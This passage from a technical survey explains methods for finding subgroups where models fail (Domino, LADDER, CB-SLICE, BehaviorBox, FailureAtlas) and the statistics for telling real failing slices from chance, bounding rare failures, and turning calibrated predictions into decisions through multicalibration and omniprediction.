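where S_j is the j-th cluster. With γ = 0, this is ordinary clustering by content. A larger γ favours clusters whose members share the same kind of error, such as missed collapsed lungs, even if they look less alike.

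### Hypotheses written by a language model

Domino can only choose descriptions from its list of phrases. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to propose explanations. For each class, it subtracts the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones. The difference represents what the misclassified images lack. LADDER then retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences from image captions or radiology reports that best match this difference. For collapsed lungs, several of the top sentences mention chest tubes.

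The language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, uses these sentences to suggest attributes that the classifier may depend on, and writes several descriptions of each one. Images that match an attribute's descriptions poorly probably lack the attribute, so they form a candidate slice. LADDER accepts the slice if its error rate is at least 10% above that of the whole class. GPT-4o processes only text, which kept its total cost to about $28. LADDER also tries to correct the classifier by retraining its last layer, for each suggested attribute, on data balanced for that attribute.

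*HiBug2* (2025) starts with a table of attributes and tags for every example, which people or models must first create. Like SliceLine, it then searches combinations of features, dropping those with too few examples. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool for developers who already suspect a problem. The developer describes a slice in words, and a language model marks which examples belong to it. The developer doesn't have to label the examples but still has to work out which slices to check.

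### Slices built from the model's own concepts

A description written by an outside model may have little to do with why the tested model failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using concept bottleneck models, which first predict labelled concepts, such as a bird's size and the background, and then base their answer only on those predictions.

CB-SLICE alters each concept prediction in turn and measures how much the model's output changes. It keeps the concepts that most influence the output on misclassified examples, then clusters those examples by their predictions for these concepts. It describes each cluster by the concepts that most strongly determine whether an example belongs to it.

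Researchers already knew that models classifying a dataset of land birds and water birds confuse the bird with its background. But the model in this test correctly classified about 80% of land birds pictured over water, so the background alone did not explain its errors. CB-SLICE found a slice of land birds that the model had wrongly judged to be medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds, and every medium-sized bird pictured at a lake is a water bird.

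### Planted slices and precision at 10

Researchers usually test these methods on failing slices they already know about. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted a slice by making one kind of example rare, by linking the correct label to an irrelevant attribute, or by corrupting some of the labels. Then they either trained a model on the data or simulated a model whose errors outside the planted slice were random.

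The score, precision at 10, is the fraction of a proposed slice's ten most typical examples, as ranked by the method, that belong to the planted slice. Only the best-matching proposed slice counts. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For 35% to 41% of the slices in photographs, depending on how the slice was planted, it also ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases.

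Domino's average precision at 10 was 0.64 for rare and mislabelled slices in photographs. The four alternatives used the same embeddings, but all scored less than half that. One of them came from a multiaccuracy algorithm, and its low score suggests that groups useful for correcting a predictor may not match concepts that people recognise. But when the model relied on an irrelevant attribute, grouping the examples by correct label and prediction worked better than Domino.

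Konforti and colleagues used the same score to compare methods on four datasets with known failing slices. These are the results for concept bottleneck models that learned to predict concepts and answers together:

| Task | Domino | HiBug2 | Spotlight | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds or water birds | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Men or women in photographs | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
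| Cats or dogs | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Sum of two digits | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The tests suited CB-SLICE because the concepts included attributes that defined known failing slices, such as the background behind a bird. They show how well the method finds failures that its concepts can express, but provide little evidence about failures for which nobody supplied a concept. Konforti and colleagues think part of CB-SLICE's lead is probably due to its clustering only misclassified examples.

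Checking only ten examples can also overstate how well a discovered slice matches a known one. On the bird dataset, 62% of Domino's ten most typical examples belonged to the known slice, but only 24% of all examples in its matching slices did. For CB-SLICE, the figures were 83% and 76%.

### Do people draw the right conclusions from slices?

When a method returns a set of examples, someone still has to work out what the examples have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, using a model that recognises objects in photographs. They showed 15 computer science students 12 sets of 20 photographs each and asked them to describe, for each set, a group of photographs on which the model seemed to fail. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar clustering method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of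 the model's errors.

Johnson and colleagues then collected photographs that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if the model was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on them than on photographs of that object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. The students' descriptions were correct for 73% of the Domino slices, 49% of the PlaneSpot slices and 35% of the random samples. Only the difference between Domino and the random samples was statistically significant.

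The students found the Domino and PlaneSpot slices easier to describe than the random errors, and their descriptions fitted more of the photographs, about 13 out of 20 compared with 9. But descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a Domino or PlaneSpot slice were no more likely to be correct (60%) than all descriptions of those slices (61%). Three students described each slice, and all three agreed on only a quarter of the slices.

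Johnson and colleagues suggest that coherent slices can mislead because the methods favour examples with errors. Suppose a car's vision system misses 10% of stop signs whatever the weather. Among 1,000 snowy photographs of stop signs there will be about 100 misses, and an algorithm could collect 20 of them into a slice. A user would describe the slice as "stop signs in snow" and could wrongly conclude that the system does worse in snow. Johnson and colleagues therefore advise users to check every hypothesis on further examples, and propose tools that look for examples contradicting it.

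### Slices for language models

Most of these methods require each output to be labelled right or wrong, but the correct label is often unclear for generated text. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) avoids this problem by looking for text that one language model predicts better than another.

BehaviorBox represents each word by an embedding of the word in its context, together with the probabilities that the two language models being compared gave it. The embedding has 768 numbers and would outweigh the two probabilities, so the method scales the probabilities up until they account for 70% of the total magnitude. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs each input from a few of 3,000 learned features. The words that activate a feature most strongly, up to 50, form a slice. BehaviorBox keeps the slice if the two models' probabilities typically differ by more than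 0.1, or by a factor of more than 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels each slice, so people only have to correct or discard the bad labels.

Tjuatja and Neubig applied the method to Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using about 80 million words of text. The chat version of the smaller Llama model predicted the text much worse overall than the base version (perplexity 13.9 versus 9.9, where lower is better). Yet the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 slices, including slices about narrative style and web content. Llama and OLMo models of the same size had almost equal perplexity but differed in more slices than any other pairs. The slices also helped predict what the models would write. In six of eight tests, the 13-billion-parameter model that was better at predicting a given string also used it significantly more often in its own text.

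This kind of comparison cannot find text that both models predict equally badly, because their probabilities for it do not differ. The study also measured how well models predict words, so a slice may have little to do with whether the models' answers are helpful or true.

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that asks a person about a few well-chosen examples. It starts with a small set of examples that someone has marked as inside or outside a slice. It then trains a classifier to recognise members of the slice, asks the person about an example the classifier is unsure of, and repeats the process.

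One experiment tested how many labels a classifier needs to recognise members of a slice, using slices that people had already defined in a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. The classifiers took Llama 3.1 8B's internal activations for each comment as input. For the slice "disagree", a neural network recognised membership with 85.8% accuracy using 250 of the 12,504 available labels. A simpler classifier needed 3,500 labels to reach 81.0%, or 1,000 to reach 83.0% when a sparse autoencoder had first processed the activations.

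The simpler classifier needed only a few hundred labels for the slices "female" and "Christian", probably because the comments share obvious words. It improved little on "disagree" and "sad" with fewer than 1,000 labels. Accuracy can be misleading for a rare slice, because a classifier that finds no members is still right about most comments. Someone also has to notice the slice first, so the method helps more with mapping a failure than with discovering it.

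### Failures that a search can miss

A clustering method can find a slice only if the embedding places its members close together. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that, on photographs, embeddings from outside models gave a precision at 10 nearly 15 percentage points higher than the tested model's own activations. The model's activations worked about as well only when the model relied on an irrelevant attribute, presumably because it then had to represent that attribute. On chest X-rays, in tests with simulated models, an embedding trained on medical images and reports scored 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the best embedding trained on images alone. A specialised embedding can therefore reveal more slices, but the method's output does not show which groups the embedding still mixes together.

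*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups examples by how a system behaves. It studies agents that fix software bugs and measures, for example, how much an agent moves between exploring the code, editing it and testing it. An evolutionary search then looks for groups of tasks with similar behaviour on which the agent mostly succeeds or mostly fails. These groups had more consistent results than those from two clustering methods. However, one of the measures compares the agent's changes with a known correct fix, and all of them require the agent to attempt the task first, so they cannot identify a risky task in advance, as a function of the input alone could.

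Even when a slice contains a real failure, its description may give the wrong cause. In the test on face photographs, CB-SLICE found a slice of misclassified women. Domino's explanation for it included "man", while another method that describes slices in words produced "native". CB-SLICE can trace an error to the concepts the model used, but it works only on concept bottleneck models and depends on accurate and complete concept labels. LADDER tests whether errors are more common when an attribute is absent, but this does not prove that its absence causes them. Changing only that attribute, as Rahul and colleagues did with the identities of their Indian personas, would give stronger evidence.

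A search of a fixed dataset also cannot find failures on inputs the dataset lacks. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give developers "a false sense of security", and recommend continuing to run standard evaluations on representative data. Another solution for generative models is to create new test inputs, as *FAILURE ATLAS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does for text-to-image models.

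FailureAtlas combines 758 things, such as "dog", with up to two of 437 attributes, such as "jumping". It turns each combination it tests into a prompt, generates 25 images and uses another model, Qwen2-VL-72B, to choose the best description of each image from a list. A combination counts as a failing slice if fewer than 80% of these choices match the prompt. If "dog" already fails, the method skips "jumping dog" and every other combination with "dog". It also learns to predict which combinations will fail and tests those first, so it finds failures roughly twice as fast.

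Chen and colleagues tested two older models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL Turbo. Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 162 of the 758 things even without attributes, and SDXL Turbo failed on 91. FailureAtlas found about 247,000 failing slices for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 440,000 for SDXL Turbo. The better model has the higher total because it had fewer early failures, so the search skipped fewer combinations.

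Testing 439,467 combinations for Stable Diffusion 1.5 required no human labels, but it did require generating about 11 million images. The results also depend on the judge's accuracy. If it misclassified more than a fifth of the correct images for some combination, it would report a failure where there was none.

The search is also limited to its vocabulary, which covers about 90% of the things and attributes in four existing benchmarks. Chen and colleagues used two of those benchmarks to build the vocabulary. They excluded proper nouns, so FailureAtlas can't test whether a model can draw specific landmarks such as Tokyo Tower.

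## Telling a real failing slice from a chance one

A search for failing slices can return convincing results even when a model is equally accurate everywhere. Some slices contain more errors than others by chance, and the search selects those slices. The measured error rate of the worst slice is therefore usually higher than its true error rate.

### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 20% in each of 100 separate slices, and an auditor has 50 examples from each. The observed error rate of a slice then varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8/50) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. A slice chosen in advance would rarely have an observed error rate as high as 35%, but the auditor can expect about that rate in the worst of the 100 slices and about 7% in the best.

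Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated this case and several others. All six summary measures they examined, including the gap between the best and worst groups, exaggerated the differences between groups. The variance across groups is the easiest to correct, because the observed variance equals, on average, the true variance plus the average sampling variance. An auditor can estimate the sampling variance and subtract it.

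Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate margins of error by resampling the data, makes this problem worse because resampling adds a second source of chance variation. In the simulation with 100 equally accurate groups, none of 1,000 bootstrap intervals for the variance contained the true value of zero. When Lum and colleagues corrected for both sources, 99.7% of the intervals contained it.

### Fresh data and corrections for many tests

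The simplest remedy is to search for slices in one part of the data and measure the chosen slice on a held-out part. The held-out examples played no part in the choice, so in the example the slice's error rate would fall back to about 20%. If a person has described the slice in words, the auditor should test all the held-out examples that fit the description, because the examples found in the search may not be typical of that group, as with the stop signs in snow.

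An auditor who tests several slices must also account for the number of tests. The p-value of a slice is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the slice were no different from the other examples. If the auditor reports every slice with a p-value below 0.05, each harmless slice has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) gives the chance of at least one false alarm among m independent slices as 1 − (1 − 0.05)^m, which is 99.4% for 100 slices. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of slices, brings this chance below 5% but causes the auditor to miss many real failures.

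The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected fraction of reported slices that are false alarms. To keep this rate below q among m slices, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most qr/m, and reports the first r slices.

For example, suppose an auditor tests ten slices with a limit of 10%, and the three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.025 and 0.028. The first three thresholds are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The third p-value is below its threshold, so the auditor reports all three slices, and only these three if no later p-value is below its own threshold. A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% level would report only the first.

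Both methods require the number of tests in advance. With Slice Finder, this number isn't known in advance because the search keeps adding conditions. Chung and colleagues therefore gave it a budget for false alarms. Each test uses some of the budget, and each significant result restores part of it.

A permutation test calculates p-values without assuming a formula for chance variation. The auditor keeps the slices fixed, shuffles the errors among the examples many times, and counts how often a slice's gap is at least as large as the observed gap. Recording the largest gap across all slices in each shuffle also shows how bad the worst slice tends to look by chance, even if the slices overlap. In the example with 100 slices, a slice would need about 21 errors in 50, twice the expected number, to have a larger gap than the worst slice in 95% of shuffles.

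### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Finding no significant gap does not show that every gap is small. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) therefore treats flagging groups on which the model performs poorly and certifying those on which it performs acceptably as separate tasks.

An auditor can flag groups by calculating a p-value for each and applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In large samples, this provably limits the false discovery rate for yes/no outcomes such as errors, even when groups overlap. The proof assumes that the auditor compares each group with a rate known in advance. In experiments that estimated this comparison rate from data, the false discovery rate still stayed far below the limit.

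They applied the method to COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people. With a 10% limit on false discoveries, they looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25.

To certify groups, Cherian and Candès calculate a bound on the model's performance for each group, so that all the bounds hold at once with a probability of, say, 95%. They resample the data many times and each time record the largest change in any group's measured performance, scaled to allow for group size. The 95th percentile of these changes determines the margin of error for every group. Without the scaling, the bounds are useless for all but the largest groups. The method also works for infinite classes of groups with a finite VC dimension.

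In one example, inputs ranged from 0 to 5, and a model's prediction intervals contained the true value 90% of the time on average. The method checked 1,275 ranges of inputs at once. It established with 95% confidence that coverage was at least 80.2% in every range of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every range of length 2.

### Patterns proposed by a language model

Researchers also use language models to question another model and describe patterns in its behaviour, such as an image generator drawing too many cats of one colour. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods that rely on the language model's judgement instead of statistical tests. They checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated false discovery rates of 40% to 95%.

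They then reserved half the queries for testing and used a version of Benjamini–Hochberg based on e-values. An e-value is like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that a pattern is real. If the pattern is not real, the gambler expects to end up with no more than $1, so a large sum is evidence for the pattern. The procedure is valid however the patterns are related. It brought the false discovery rate close to the 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer real patterns on average with the same number of queries.

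Part of this loss comes from having to fix the maximum number of patterns, K, in advance. At a 10% limit, reporting k patterns requires each to have an e-value of at least 10K/k. If K is 100, reporting just one pattern requires an e-value of 1,000, even if the language model tests only 20. DISCO, a new method, uses the number actually tested, which would reduce the requirement to about 200, but it restricts how long each pattern can be tested and what the language model can see of the results when it chooses what to test next. DISCO found more real patterns than the other methods with the same 10% limit.

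### JANUS: comparing real properties with shuffled ones

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tried to separate real error patterns from chance ones in small audits of Claude Haiku 4.5. Their procedure, JANUS, combines shuffling with a held-out set:

1. List yes/no properties of the examples, such as "the question is long", before looking at the errors. Divide the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set.
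2. For each property, calculate the gap between the error rates of discovery examples with and without it.
3. Create decoys by repeatedly choosing a property at random and shuffling its yes/no labels among the examples. A decoy applies to as many examples as the original, but any link with the errors is due to chance.
4. Find the smallest threshold τ at which (L/K) · D(τ)/R(τ) is at most 0.10. Here L is the number of real properties, K is the number of decoys, and R(τ) and D(τ) are the numbers of each with a gap of at least τ in either direction. The ratio estimates the fraction of selected properties that are false alarms.
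5. Confirm a selected property if its gap in the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points, with enough examples on both sides.

The first audit used 160 questions that asked the model to find a code in a set of linked tables. Some questions required three lookups to get from a project to its code, and others required one. The model answered 102 correctly. JANUS tested ten properties against 200 decoys and confirmed six:

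| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Discovery gap (points) | Holdout gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lookup chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain and indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question and confusingly similar rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain and confusingly similar rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
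| Long chain and flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the ends of tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The first five all involve long chains, so they probably reflect one difficulty, which Repantis and colleagues had built into the test.

JANUS confirmed none of the properties it tested on samples from two public benchmarks. The model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 56 of 115 on LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long texts. None of the 7 properties tested on MuSiQue or the 41 on LongBench v2 passed even the discovery stage.

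SliceLine found a LongBench slice with a 93% error rate, compared with 51% overall. In a separate analysis of the LongBench answers, 20 of 34 properties had a gap of at least 10 points in the discovery set, but only one had a larger gap than 95% of the decoys. Even that property's gap shrank from 36 points in the discovery set to 5 in the holdout set.

### False alarms compared with Benjamini–Hochberg

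The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, applied to permutation p-values with a 10% limit and the same holdout check, confirmed the same six patterns in the first audit and none on the benchmarks. To compare false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors in each audit 50,000 times, which removed any real pattern. JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 3.3% of shuffles for the first audit, 2.6% for MuSiQue and 8.5% for LongBench v2, compared with 1.4%, 1.6% and 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

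JANUS did worst on LongBench v2 because it compared 41 properties with only 100 decoys. It selects any property whose gap is larger than every decoy's. If all 141 gaps are due to chance, the probability that the largest belongs to a real property is 41/141, or 29%, ignoring ties and overlaps. In the experiment, 23% of shuffles produced a selection before the holdout check. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced confirmed false alarms from 8.4% to 3.7% in a separate run. Standard permutation tests with Benjamini–Hochberg therefore seem the better choice for a fixed list of properties.

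### How large a failure a small audit can detect

The power of an audit is the probability that it detects a failure of a given size. Repantis and colleagues estimated it by simulating audits in which one property raised the true error rate from 40% to a higher level. Each property applied to about half the examples.

| Simulated audit | 5-point gap confirmed | 10-point gap confirmed | 15-point gap confirmed | Gap needed for 80% power |
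|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables, 160 examples | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | about 37 points |
| MuSiQue, 150 examples | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | about 37 points |
| LongBench v2, 115 examples | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | about 46 points |

A clean audit of this size is therefore weak evidence against moderate failures. If the model had an error rate of 55% on half the questions and 40% on the rest, JANUS would miss the difference more than nine times in ten.

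Larger samples help, but the 10-point minimum in the holdout check limits how much. A true gap of exactly 10 points passes this check only about half the time, however many examples the auditor collects. By an approximation in the paper, the auditor needs about 280 holdout examples for a 15-point gap to have an 80% chance of passing if half the examples have the property, and about 1,500 if only 5% have it. The discovery stage needs further examples in both cases.

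### Failures too rare to appear in testing

Some failures are so rare that an audit will probably contain none. If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so an auditor who sees no failures can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing at this confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures.

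If n prompts from a group produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on that group's failure rate is about 3/n. Only prompts from that group count towards n. If 3,000 prompts produce no failures, the overall limit is 0.1%, but for a group that sent 30 of them it is about 10%. If a group sends one in a thousand prompts, collecting three million of its prompts takes about three billion random draws. Drug developers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups by age or sex. To be 95% confident in the limits for 100 groups at once, the auditor must replace 3/n with about 7.6/n.

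*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a published evaluation that found no cases of a certain misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the 3/n rule, this is compatible with a rate as high as about 1 in 930. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that failures almost impossible to observe in testing will occur in public use because models are used at such a large scale. At ten million responses a day, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about ten times daily.

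Auditors can sometimes estimate such rates with fewer trials. Reichherzer and colleagues study failures that fine-tuning has made rare. They undo the change that fine-tuning made to the model's output probabilities, then keep shifting the probabilities in the same direction, beyond the original model, until the failure becomes common. They measure the failure rate there and extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model. With about 1,000 labelled outputs, they could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. However, the method needs access to the model before and after fine-tuning, and someone must specify the failure and the test prompts in advance.

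In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful output, then use the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in actual use.

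For AI agents, even a test record with no safety failures can mean different things depending on how the task works. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous four-step task in which an agent has failed all ten test attempts at each step. It calculates, with 97.5% confidence, how many attempts at individual steps the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The number is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at any step in actual use than in the test, which the test cannot check.

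## From calibrated predictions to good decisions in every group

Protecting people in every group requires a rule that turns a predictor's scores into actions, and a guarantee about the results of those actions in each group. Finding a failing group, or estimating its risk accurately, is not enough. A predictor may correctly estimate that a chatbot's responses harm 30% of the users in some group, but the estimate alone does not reduce that harm.

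### A rule for releasing responses

Suppose a predictor p estimates the probability that a response will cause harm. The operator releases a response only if its score p(x) is at most t, and withholds the rest. If the group-weighted multicalibration error is at most ε, then every group g in the class satisfies

Pr[harm | g and released] ≤ t + ε / Pr(g and released).

To see why, let A be the set of released responses in g, and let 1_A be 1 for responses in A and 0 for all others. The probability of a harmful response in A splits into two parts:

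E[y · 1_A] = E[p(x) · 1_A] + E[(y − p(x)) · 1_A].

The first part is at most t · Pr(A), because every released response has a score of at most t. The second part sums the group's calibration gaps over the scores from 0 to t, weighted by the mass of each cell. It is at most ε, because ε limits the total size of these gaps over all scores. Dividing by Pr(A) gives the bound.

With t = 0.01 and ε = 0.0005, consider a group whose released responses make up 0.02 of all responses. The second term is 0.0005/0.02 = 0.025, so the harm rate is at most 0.035. The operator wanted a limit of 1% but can promise this group only 3.5%. The promise weakens quickly for smaller groups:

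| Group's released responses, as a share of all responses | Limit on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 2% | 3.5% |
| 0.2% | 26% |
| 0.05% | none |

A stricter threshold can raise the limit on a group's harm rate, because the same calibration error is divided by a smaller share of responses. If lowering t to 0.005 halves the group's released responses to 0.01 of the total, the limit rises from 0.035 to 0.055, even though the true harm rate may well have fallen.

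At the general rate of ε⁻³, multicalibration with an error of 0.0005 takes about 8 billion labelled examples. However, the proof requires much less than multicalibration. For a fixed threshold t, it uses only one average per group, the total error over scores up to t. These averages form a small family of outcome indistinguishability tests, for which the number of examples grows only as ε⁻². For a million groups, the same error then takes about 55 million examples.

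The rule limits harm but does not make the chatbot useful. If the predictor gives everyone in the first group a score of 0.30, the operator withholds every response to them, including the 70% that would have been harmless. With a sharper predictor, the operator could release many of those, but the bound does not require one. The labels must also record the harm a response would cause if released. An operator who withholds all high-scoring responses no longer observes their outcomes, so they cannot check those scores against new data.

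### When a person makes the decision

Many predictors advise a person instead of triggering an automatic rule. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that perfectly calibrated scores can make it practically impossible for that person to find the best decisions. They assume that a rational person who would treat a patient at a given score and level of their own confidence would also treat the patient if either were higher.

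Suppose a doctor is either doubtful or confident that a treatment will help, the predictor gives a score of 0.4 or 0.6, and the four combinations are equally common. The table shows how many patients benefit:

| | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubtful | 55% | 30% |
| Doctor confident | 25% | 90% |
| All patients | 40% | 60% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's confidence is also informative, since 57.5% of patients benefit when the doctor is confident and 42.5% when the doctor is doubtful. If treatment is worthwhile when more than half of patients benefit, a doubtful doctor should treat the patients with the lower score and not those with the higher one, which no sensible doctor would guess.

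Multicalibration on the groups "doctor doubtful" and "doctor confident" solves the problem. The corrected scores match the four rates in the table, so the best policy is to treat everyone with a score above 0.5. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that, in general, multicalibration with respect to the person's own confidence allows a policy that is sensible in this way and nearly optimal. The predictor needs the doctor's estimate as an input, because otherwise no function in the class can pick out these groups. In data from four tasks where people received advice from a classifier, decisions tended to be better on the tasks where the scores fitted people's own confidence in this way, although comparing different tasks gives only indirect evidence.

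### One predictor for many purposes

The release threshold depends on how bad the operator judges releasing a harmful response to be, compared with withholding a harmless one. Suppose the first error carries a loss of C and the second a loss of 1. For a response with harm probability p, releasing has an expected loss of C · p and withholding has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the operator should release it if p ≤ 1/(1 + C). A medical service with C = 99 would use a threshold of 0.01, and a fiction-writing tool with C = 4 would use 0.2.

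The same calculation works for any loss function ℓ(y, a), which gives the cost of action a when the outcome is y. The best action for a score p is

k_ℓ(p) = the action a that minimises p · ℓ(1, a) + (1 − p) · ℓ(0, a).

This is optimal if the scores are the true probabilities, which no learned predictor can promise. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, define a weaker property that learned predictors can have. An omnipredictor for a family of losses and a class C of competing decision rules satisfies

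E[ℓ(y, k_ℓ(p(x)))] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + δ for every loss ℓ in the family.

The competitor may be different for each loss and may have been trained specifically for that loss. The omnipredictor has to match it without any more data.

Ordinary classifiers cannot do this. In one of the paper's examples, inputs have two features, x₁ and x₂, each between 0.1 and 1, and the outcome is positive with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best classifier marks an input as positive when x₁ > x₂. If a missed positive is four times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is x₁ > x₂/4. This change rotates the dividing line, so moving the first classifier's cutoff cannot produce the second classifier.

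### Why multicalibration is enough

Gopalan and colleagues prove that a predictor with multicalibration error α is an omnipredictor with δ = 2αB, for every loss that is convex in the action and changes by at most B per unit of action. For some losses, such as the exponential loss, δ includes a small extra term. Their version of multicalibration also covers competitors c with values other than 0 and 1. It requires that, among inputs that share a score, the covariance between c(x) and the outcome is at most α on average over the scores.

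The proof compares the omnipredictor with a competitor c on the inputs that share a score v:

1. Replace c's actions by two averages, one over the inputs with outcome 1 and one over those with outcome 0. Because the loss is convex, this cannot increase c's expected loss.
2. Replace both averages by c's overall average. Multicalibration ensures that the three are close, because c is almost uncorrelated with the outcome at this score. Averaged over all scores, this step costs at most αB for each outcome, or 2αB in total.
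3. The competitor now takes the same action for every input with score v. The outcome occurs a fraction v of the time, so no single action is better than k_ℓ(v).

In other words, once the score is known, the competitor has almost no information left that would justify treating two inputs differently.

The bound is weaker when one kind of mistake carries a very large loss. For the medical service, B is 99, so a multicalibration error of 0.001 allows an excess loss of about 0.2. By comparison, withholding every response would incur a loss of at most 1.

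The guarantee also depends on convexity. In a counterexample by Gopalan and colleagues, inputs have three random yes/no attributes, and the outcome is 1 when an even number of them are "yes". Every weighted sum of the attributes is uncorrelated with the outcome, so a predictor that always gives 0.5 has no multicalibration error for the class of such sums. Decisions based on this score are wrong half the time. But the rule "at least two attributes are yes", which applies a cutoff to a weighted sum, is wrong only a quarter of the time. The guarantee covers weighted sums but not cutoffs applied to them, so a developer who wants to match such rules must include them in the class.

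### A cheaper route to the same decisions

Omniprediction does not require full multicalibration. As Dwork and colleagues note, a later version of the theorem, which also covers non-convex losses, assumes only that the predictor is multiaccurate and calibrated overall. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) shows that, for a set of convex losses that includes the logistic loss, achieving both properties takes about as much computation as achieving multiaccuracy alone.

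The argument starts with simulated outcomes. If outcomes really were drawn with probability p(x), then k_ℓ(p(x)) would be the best action by definition, and no competitor could beat it. The conclusion carries over to real outcomes if the expected losses are nearly the same in both cases. For a decision rule a(x), the difference between them is

E[(y − p(x)) · Δ(a(x))], where Δ(a) = ℓ(1, a) − ℓ(0, a).

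This has to be close to zero for the omnipredictor's own decisions, which depend only on the score, and for each competitor's decisions, which need not depend on the score. Neither condition requires checking every score within every group.

In the release example, Δ is C for releasing and −1 for withholding. The omnipredictor's own decisions therefore pass if its scores are right on average over all inputs and over the inputs it releases, which is the same kind of average that the release rule used. For the competitors, the condition is multiaccuracy applied to Δ(c(x)) instead of c(x). This resolves the counterexample because Δ can turn a weighted sum into a yes/no decision.

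Even calibrated multiaccuracy is stronger than omniprediction requires, because it checks each score separately. It is also subject to the ε^(−5/2) lower bound from Gibbs and Tibshirani's *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025). Checking only whether the scores up to each threshold are right on average avoids this bound. Noarov and Roth obtain omnipredictors with fixed scores from about ε⁻² examples, times a factor logarithmic in the number of competitors and thresholds. For a million competitors and ε = 0.01, that is about 180,000 examples, compared with 1.1 million for multicalibration on a million groups.

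### Omniprediction within each group

An omnipredictor can match its competitors on average and still do much worse in a small group. Gopalan and colleagues derive an omniprediction guarantee for each group from multicalibration on a richer class. For example, a predictor multicalibrated on decision trees of depth 5 is an omnipredictor within every group that a tree of depth 3 can define, compared with decision rules that are trees of depth 2. The error is divided by the group's mass, as in the release rule.

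Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, improve on this. A panpredictor satisfies, for every loss ℓ, group g and competitor h,

E[ℓ(y, k_ℓ(p(x))) | g] ≤ E[ℓ(y, h(x)) | g] + ε/√P_g,

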